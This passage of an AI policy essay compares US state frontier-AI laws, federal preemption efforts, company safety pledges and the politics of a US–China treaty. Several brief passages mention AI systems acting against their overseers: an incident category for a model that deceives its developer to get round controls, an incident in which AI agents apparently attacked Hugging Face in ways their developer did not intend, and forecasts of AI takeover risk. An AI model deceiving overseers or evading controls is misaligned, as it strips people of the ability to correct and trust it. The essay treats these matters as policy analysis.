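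New York's drafters seem to have copied a cross-reference that no longer fits. California's rule on quarterly risk summaries is in its section on transparency, and a later clause that keeps the summaries confidential refers to that section. New York moved the rule to its section on reporting, but its confidentiality clause still refers to the section on transparency.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with California's and removed the ban. New York kept some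 provisions of its own, including the 72-hour deadline and a duty to file a statement naming the developer's owners and contacts.

Illinois took the list of framework subjects from California and both of these ideas from New York, then added an audit requirement. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements and follows its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the developer's models are safe. New York had dropped a similar requirement after heavy influence from industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

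Copying therefore weakened the law in New York and strengthened it in Illinois. Companies have a reason to prefer similar laws, since they can comply with all of them at once. OpenAI endorsed the shared template as a route to a national standard and called the process "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. One developer has published a voluntary framework to match the three laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

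There is less copying across borders. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on high-impact uses, as the EU's does, but its compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, like California's. Siegmann and Anderljung think China is more likely than the United States to adopt EU-inspired rules because it has adopted such rules before, but they do not expect China to copy protections against the state's own use of AI.

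### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress can override state law, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states over them and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws like Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

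Colorado had already replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Those lawsuits may have contributed to the change, which suggests that the federal government can discourage state rules even if it cannot cancel them. The lawsuits did not stop Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315 on 6 July.

The main proposal in Congress is Trahan and Obernolte's bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The bill introduced in July would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the three state laws. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override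 weaker state laws but not stricter ones.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to that change and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 votes the bill would need.

Industry opposes state AI laws on the grounds that companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules. The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and estimated that federal pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that the savings figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The objection to multiple sets of rules is reasonable for AI rules in general but weak for frontier safety, where the three laws are nearly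 the same.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a similar bill there. He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The California effect would arguably be strongest if a federal law were based on the state template, but it would end if a federal law overrode the states and put little in their place.

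### Institutes that share tests

Governments that disagree about rules may still agree on how to measure what a model can do. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes have also dropped the word "safety" from their names.

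In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered ten languages and then AI agents, including tests for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

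This work is slow, but a shared threshold is of little use if two laboratories testing the same model would disagree about whether it exceeds the threshold. This was one of the problems with the Seoul ministers' promise to define thresholds for severe risk.

The network cannot make a developer submit a model or delay a release. The American member's mandate includes resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation, so it may accept a common test but still oppose any rule that depends on the result. China does not belong to the network. Its association of AI safety organisations, founded in 2025, could join a test without the Chinese government joining a treaty, though American officials might worry that the association would learn more about finding weaknesses in models.

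### Companies that copy one another

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities and a pause if the safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to publish risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

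California's legislators noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report enough. SB 53 then required large developers by law to publish and follow such frameworks. Polyakova thinks that legislators cannot keep up with technology, and that rules companies build into their own models may be the future of governing it.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, and Semafor reported that it would no longer stop development if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic had been the first company to make the pledge, and it dropped it in line with the race logic of the prisoner's dilemma. The change also seems hard to reconcile with the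 Seoul commitments, although each company sets its own thresholds and nobody rules on breaches. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because a developer can revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Seven months later Amodei tried to change what his rivals were doing. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, came after the staff letter with a similar name. It proposed three steps:

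1. outside evaluators who work inside AI companies;
2. coordination within the industry on the pace of progress;
3. cooperation between governments worldwide.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step regardless of what others did. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Musk expressed agreement in a post, "Dario is right", that made no commitment. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he noted that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

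OpenAI could match the evaluator pledge within days because a company can host evaluators without slowing its AI development. No company can carry out the second step alone, but the evaluators may help with it, since they could see each company's work and reassure its rivals that it is keeping a later agreement.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

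| Pledge | Who made it | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, from several continents | Set risk thresholds, and stop if they cannot keep risks below them |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Let outside evaluators work inside the company |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |

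The accord brought in Meta and xAI, which had not promised embedded evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. Illinois will require roughly the same kind of external auditor from 2028 and will fine companies that refuse. The accord applies in every state and includes companies that might have fought such a law, but they can abandon it more easily than they could the Illinois requirement.

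### Developers who do not need the market

A law that relies on market access has little power over a developer that gives its model away. A Chinese company can publish weights for anyone in Europe to download while earning its money at home. The AI Act still applies to models that foreign developers release in Europe, but regulators would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property there. Siegmann and Anderljung add that companies often already make separate products for China, so a Chinese developer could fairly easily follow European rules only in Europe.

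Compute thresholds may also exempt efficient developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. V3 alarmed American investors and officials, but none of the four laws would have classed it as a frontier or systemic-risk model on compute alone. Newer models may well use more compute.

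Some Chinese developers have also made safety commitments. Zhipu signed in Seoul, and in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments covering testing and transparency. The domestic commitments look similar to Western pledges and are presumably just as easy to drop. The Chinese government could enforce them, but foreigners would have no way to check whether it did.

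### Would shared practice make a treaty easier?

Supporters of local rules reply that these rules help prepare for a treaty, even if they don't replace one. Negotiators could start with definitions that companies already use and tests that several institutes have compared. Companies that have paid for audits and reporting systems would lose less from an international requirement, and might want it imposed on their foreign rivals.

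In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used ozone-depleting chemicals. When stricter limits seemed likely in the 1980s, the US chemical industry came to support international limits, partly because it did not want to face restrictions that its foreign competitors escaped.

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) proposes starting with a narrow technical agreement on preventing catastrophe, leaving out the values that divide governments, and adding other subjects later. She points out that companies can often agree on technical standards when their governments disagree, so she would give companies seats alongside states. But her scheme would also let governments veto basic ethical standards, so the disputes she wants to avoid could easily return.

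Shared practice would help most with a treaty on incident reports and audits. It would help much less with the MIRI draft's limits on training, since none of the four laws caps compute or requires chips to be registered. Governments may also treat voluntary pledges as a reason not to negotiate. Trump signed the accord a week after rejecting global controls at the UN.

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing has no public definition of an incident. Negotiators could borrow the definition of "critical safety incident" that all three American states use, but they would also inherit its gaps. It has four categories, two of which require a death or an injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means damage on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test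 designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face does not seem to fit the first three categories, and whether it fits the fourth is debatable.

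## How the two routes depend on each other

An American president who wanted a binding agreement on AI would have to bargain with Xi Jinping and then find 67 votes in the Senate. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam called this kind of negotiation a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators from each country try to agree on a text. At the second, each needs approval at home, whether from a parliament, a ruling party, the army or the voters. A country's win-set contains every deal that would get that approval, so an agreement is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

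Diplomats work mostly at the first level, while campaigners, advisers and company staff work mostly at the second, where they can widen or narrow the range of deals the diplomats can make.

### A treaty in the Senate, 1963

By early 1963 the United States had lowered its demand from eight to seven inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, still far more than the Soviet Union would allow. Khrushchev told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between him and Kennedy, that he had talked his ministers into three and could not go back for more. Kennedy did not expect the Senate to accept so few. Both leaders wanted a treaty, but their win-sets, the deals each could get approved at home, did not overlap.

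They resolved this by leaving underground tests out of the ban, which then needed no inspectors on Soviet soil because each side could detect tests of other kinds from a distance. Negotiators finished the treaty in July, but Kennedy still had to get it through the Senate, and letters to Congress were running about 15 to 1 against it. Cousins, who had helped to found a group opposed to nuclear testing, helped to organise a citizens' committee that bought advertisements and recruited church leaders, scientists and trade unionists. Mothers had already been protesting for two years about radioactive fallout in milk. By September, support in polls had reached about 80 per cent.

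The Joint Chiefs of Staff would support the treaty only with safeguards, including a vigorous programme of underground tests and preparations to resume testing in the atmosphere, and Kennedy agreed to these. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed.

It is hard to say how many of the 80 votes the campaign won, because Kennedy was lobbying senators at the same time and the safeguards reassured some of them. But the safeguards also had a drawback, as the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

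An AI treaty would start from a worse position. Even if all 56 Democrats in the new Senate voted for it, it would need 11 Republicans to reach the required two-thirds. The few rich companies with the most to lose could also organise more easily than the people the treaty would protect, who are scattered across the whole population. An executive agreement would avoid the Senate vote, but the next president could abandon it. The nuclear deal with Iran was an agreement of this kind and barely lasted two years, as the writer Scott Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A*. Ratified treaties can lapse too, as New START did in 2026.

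Far fewer people can block a deal in China. That probably gives Xi a wider win-set, but Putnam noticed that this can be a disadvantage in bargaining. An American negotiator can refuse a demand by saying the Senate would never accept it, whereas Xi would struggle to blame his parliament. A narrow win-set can therefore get a country better terms, if it doesn't prevent the deal.

Governments also try to widen their own win-sets. On 10 November, before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an American audience that the AI dialogue with China would guard against misunderstandings. He added that the two countries would keep competing and that nobody should have illusions about their differences, The Straits Times reported. These assurances made the dialogue easier to defend at home, though they did nothing to help the Chinese side.

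### Having a plan before the crisis

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 why a proposal can stall for years and then pass within months. He interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy, and concluded that three things develop more or less separately. Officials notice problems, specialists work out policies, and elections and public opinion change what politicians will support. When all three come together, often after a disaster or a change of government, a policy window opens. It closes when attention moves on, when sympathetic officials leave, or when politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

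Specialists rarely have time to design a good policy during a brief opportunity for political change, so those who already have a proposal have a large advantage. *Introducing Plan A* borrows this argument from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens only in a crisis and that the outcome depends on who has a plausible plan ready. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It describes how the United States and China could agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while inspecting each other's data centres. The group recommends this Plan A but does not predict that it will happen.

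Chernobyl is perhaps the best historical support for preparing a text in advance. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. By 26 September, governments had adopted a convention obliging states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. It took effect a month later. Negotiators moved this fast partly because they could start from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on the same subject in 1985. The convention required states to share information after an accident but did not require them to shut down reactors, so it is a precedent for sharing AI incident reports but a weak one for limits on training.

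A text also needs people who can explain it to a minister within days. In the spring of 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed several governments. CeSIA's co-founder tried in those weeks to talk to French officials about loss of control, and admits that the group was too slow. Many officials treated Mythos purely as a cybersecurity problem, and some dismissed it as marketing. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, argues that an alarming event changes minds only if people already believe that such an event signals danger, can recognise it quickly, and see an obvious thing to do next. On her account, campaigners have to do much of their work before the event, and a ready plan gives people the obvious next step.

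Kingdon studied a single government, but an agreement between the United States and China needs a policy window in both countries at about the same time. In 2023 Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the advice on unofficial talks discussed earlier, was about 70 per cent confident that if American policy elites became gravely worried about AI, their Chinese counterparts would do so within a year. He reasoned that both would see the same accidents and read the same publications.

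### What led to what in 2026

The events of July to November 2026 look like a policy window, with an alarming incident followed by letters, pledges, declarations and summits. But the order of events does not prove that one caused another. In the table, "documented" means that participants themselves made the connection, which is good evidence of influence but does not prove that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one.

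| Possible link | Dates | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack → staff letter | 21 to 28 July | Plausible | The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure by a week, but it concerns automated AI research, and collecting over 1,100 signatures may have taken longer |
| Staff letter → Amodei's essay | 28 July to 12 September | Plausible | Amodei signed the letter and used similar words, but may already have held these views |
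| Amodei's essay → OpenAI's pledge on evaluators | September | Documented | Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment |
| Amodei's essay → White House Accord | 12 to 29 September | Plausible | Both involve outside checks on companies |
| Hugging Face attack → US–China incident channel | July to 25 September | Plausible | The channel is for incidents, but the leaders had agreed to an AI dialogue in May |
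| Call for Control → US–China incident channel | 21 to 25 September | Coincidence | Officials were discussing the channel before the Call appeared |
| Call for Control → Paris Call | 21 September to 9 November | Documented | The French text lists the earlier appeal among the efforts it builds on |
| US–China deal → talks in Shenzhen | 25 September to 19 November | Documented | Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue |
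| British institute's warning → Burnham's G20 plan | November | Documented | Burnham cited the warning |
| British parliamentarians' letter → Burnham's G20 plan | September to November | Plausible | The plan resembles part of their request, but he had other reasons |

The incident channel is the most important case because it is the only new arrangement here between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Berkowitz reported that Bessent was already discussing it with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. The officials who negotiate tariffs were therefore already talking about AI before 20 national leaders issued the Call for Control on the Monday and Amodei and Altman addressed the Security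 Council on the Wednesday, so neither event can have put the channel on the agenda.

The attack on Hugging Face could have led the two governments to add an incident channel to their agenda over the summer. It gave both a recent example of AI agents doing something their developer had not intended, which is the kind of case where the channel would be useful. But because of the May agreement, they would probably have held some kind of dialogue anyway. An official's account of why the channel was added would settle the question, but none seems to be public.

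Of the four documented links, one is between two companies and another is between two declarations. The third runs from a deal between the United States and China to further talks, and the fourth runs from a British government institute to the British prime minister. None runs from a public campaign to a concession by the United States or China. Trump was still rejecting global control of AI at the APEC summit, two weeks after the midterm elections. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had become obvious and several policies were ready, but American politics had not changed enough for a binding policy to be adopted.

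There also seems to have been less preparation than the number of treaty drafts suggests. In late November, more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, Washington and Beijing had not published a definition of an incident. In 1986 governments completed a full convention five months after an accident. Perhaps Washington and Beijing wanted less this time, but they also had no shared guidelines to start from.

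### Is political will the bottleneck?

Some campaigners conclude that there are enough plans but too few politicians who want to carry them out. CeSIA's co-founder, who runs an organisation that would benefit if donors agreed with this view, points to cheap precautions that remain optional. The US government's AI plan mentioned screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a dangerous virus, but there is still no general legal requirement to screen them. One rating ranks Anthropic highest among AI companies for managing risk, at 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice of every rival would score 59 per cent.

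Officials also hear little about the worst risks. Of 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, only about 7 per cent raised concerns such as loss of control, and fewer than 1 per cent discussed threats to humanity's existence. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress (7 per cent) had publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as humans, though the number had been doubling about every five and a half months. The co-founder cites an estimate that American AI governance groups employ 3.6 researchers for every advocate, but would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates for each researcher.

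Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has estimated how much greater political will might reduce the risk of an AI takeover. In his "Plan D", which is roughly today's situation, perhaps ten people inside each AI company try to get safety measures adopted. In "Plan A", governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI development. He tentatively put the risk at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A. He has since raised his Plan A estimate to about 19 per cent, so the relative reduction in risk has fallen from 84 per cent to 58 per cent.

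These are one forecaster's judgements, and there is no record of past AI takeovers to check them against. The scenarios they compare also differ in more than political will. Governments that carried out Plan A would also have working inspections and years of extra safety research, so political will alone cannot explain the whole reduction.

The likelihood of Plan A matters too. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of it or something similar at 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If, for simplicity, Plan D is the only alternative, Greenblatt's newer figures give an overall risk of 43.7 per cent when Plan A has a 5 per cent chance and 39.8 per cent when it has a 20 per cent chance. On these numbers, a campaign that raised the chance of an agreement from 5 to 20 per cent would reduce the overall risk by about four percentage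 points. That would be an enormous achievement if the estimates are roughly right, but the world would still be in great danger.

Guest's 2023 recommendation was much more modest. He thought the equivalent of about eight full-time people, with a range of four to twelve, should spend the following two years working on agreements between the United States and China to regulate the training of powerful models. About 100 people then worked on AI governance out of concern for the long-term future. His figure excluded technical work on monitoring chips, which he considered extremely valuable and which has other uses.

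Guest kept the number to eight people because he thought an agreement was out of reach until political elites, and probably the public, became far more worried about extreme risks. In his view, pushing hard before then would waste effort. He also saw little point in a half-hearted push, because a successful one would need 20 to 30 people, nearly a third of the field. Until an exceptional opportunity came up, he thought the eight should study strategy, write concrete proposals and watch for openings.

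Guest and CeSIA's co-founder agree that political will was missing. They differ mainly over whether a few hundred specialists can create it or should prepare for events to create it. Guest's advice made an exception for exceptional opportunities. For example, if world leaders seriously expressed interest in an AI safety agreement, he would want something like 20 to 30 people to pursue it. That exception now looks important because the Call for Control arguably fits his example, although the two leaders he cared about most did not sign it.

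### An invented example

A shortage of political will can make an agreement unlikely even when there is a good chance of a workable plan. Suppose an agreement requires both political will, with a probability of 0.1, and a workable plan, with a probability of 0.5 (both numbers are invented). The chance of success is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, but only if the two are independent.

| Change | Calculation | Chance of success |
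|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.5 | 5% |
| Add 0.1 to will | 0.2 × 0.5 | 10% |
| Add 0.1 to the plan | 0.1 × 0.6 | 6% |

Adding 0.1 to will doubles the chance of success, while adding 0.1 to the plan raises it by only a fifth, to 6 per cent. But the campaigns that build will and the research that improves the plan may have very different prices. Raising will from 0.1 to 0.12 would also bring the chance to 6 per cent, so a donor should fund research if the money that adds 0.1 to the plan would add less than 0.02 to will.

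A crisis also changes how much a better plan helps. If a shock raises will to 0.6, the extra 0.1 on the plan adds 6 percentage points instead of 1. Somebody has to do that work before the crisis, when it appears to add little. Will also depends partly on the plan. A minister may take a danger more seriously after seeing a practical way to reduce it, and an obviously unworkable plan can make the whole subject look foolish.

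### Time, hostile governments and technical leads

Guest expected a signed agreement to take about four years from the start of widespread alarm in both countries, with a range of two to eight. If the alarm began in the summer of 2026, which is a generous assumption, the agreement would arrive around 2030. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If both are right, a treaty negotiated at a normal pace will come too late, and the best hope is a quick executive agreement based on existing drafts. A fellowship that trains junior aides would also be much less valuable, because few of them will be senior by 2028. If powerful AI takes until the 2040s, training people becomes much more worthwhile and there is less reason to accept a hastily written agreement.

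*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the loudest objection to the plan is that superintelligence is not coming soon. Someone who believes that should reject an expensive slowdown, however well designed. Low political will may partly reflect this honest disagreement, in which case more briefings will have limited effect.

When the government opposes a treaty, the treaty's supporters can push for state laws, or try to persuade other countries or the next government. The AI Futures Project expects AI to dominate the 2028 presidential election and a new president to act in 2029. But a reader of its announcement objected that the scenario takes the domestic politics for granted. The reader argued that most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, and that a candidate trying to look tough on unpopular AI companies might promise to nationalise them. So voters could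 care a lot about AI without the election leading to a treaty.

Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should first regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules, 80,000 Hours reports. He argues that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Under this approach, a national law, which is a bottom-up achievement, becomes the opening offer for an international agreement. This works best for a country with a comfortable lead. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months of an American pause, which leaves little time for China to respond.

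A country with a wide lead can restrain itself more safely but is less interested in a deal. The country behind has more reason to want one, and Alexander thinks China might welcome an agreement partly because an enforced tie is better than losing. As the gap narrows, the leader gains more from binding its rival and can less safely slow down alone, so international negotiations become more urgent.

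### How one route can damage the other

A weak agreement can use up the political will that a stronger one would need. After the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground, the fallout mostly stopped and so did much of the protest, but the arms race continued. An unused incident channel could have a similar effect if politicians cite it as proof that they have dealt with AI. Greenblatt is less worried about partial deals. He thinks Plan A would still help in a reduced or poorly executed form, and that bad versions could develop into better ones, provided they include verification and extensive openness about research. The September deal between the US and China includes neither, as far as outsiders can tell.

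Campaigns can also narrow a win-set, for example by making AI safety look like a Democratic cause. Treaty advocates can in turn hinder local campaigners. A modest state bill on incident reports is harder to pass if opponents can connect it to a plan for Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

Both routes also draw on the same small group of people. By one count, about 500 people now work in AI safety governance, so 30 people working on a treaty would be a much smaller share of the field than in 2023. But relatively few can explain both chip monitoring and Senate procedure, and if one of those few spends a month on a treaty's article on inspections, a state legislature goes without technical advice for that month.

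Success on one route can easily obstruct the other, as one part of Plan A shows. To discourage cheating, the plan suggests that each power could build new data centres in countries where its rival could destroy them without starting a war. American data centres might go in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. A critic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* could not imagine Canadian voters allowing this. The article replies that this is not an especially hard part of the problem if the project pays well enough. In November, however, American voters approved nearly every ballot measure limiting data centres.
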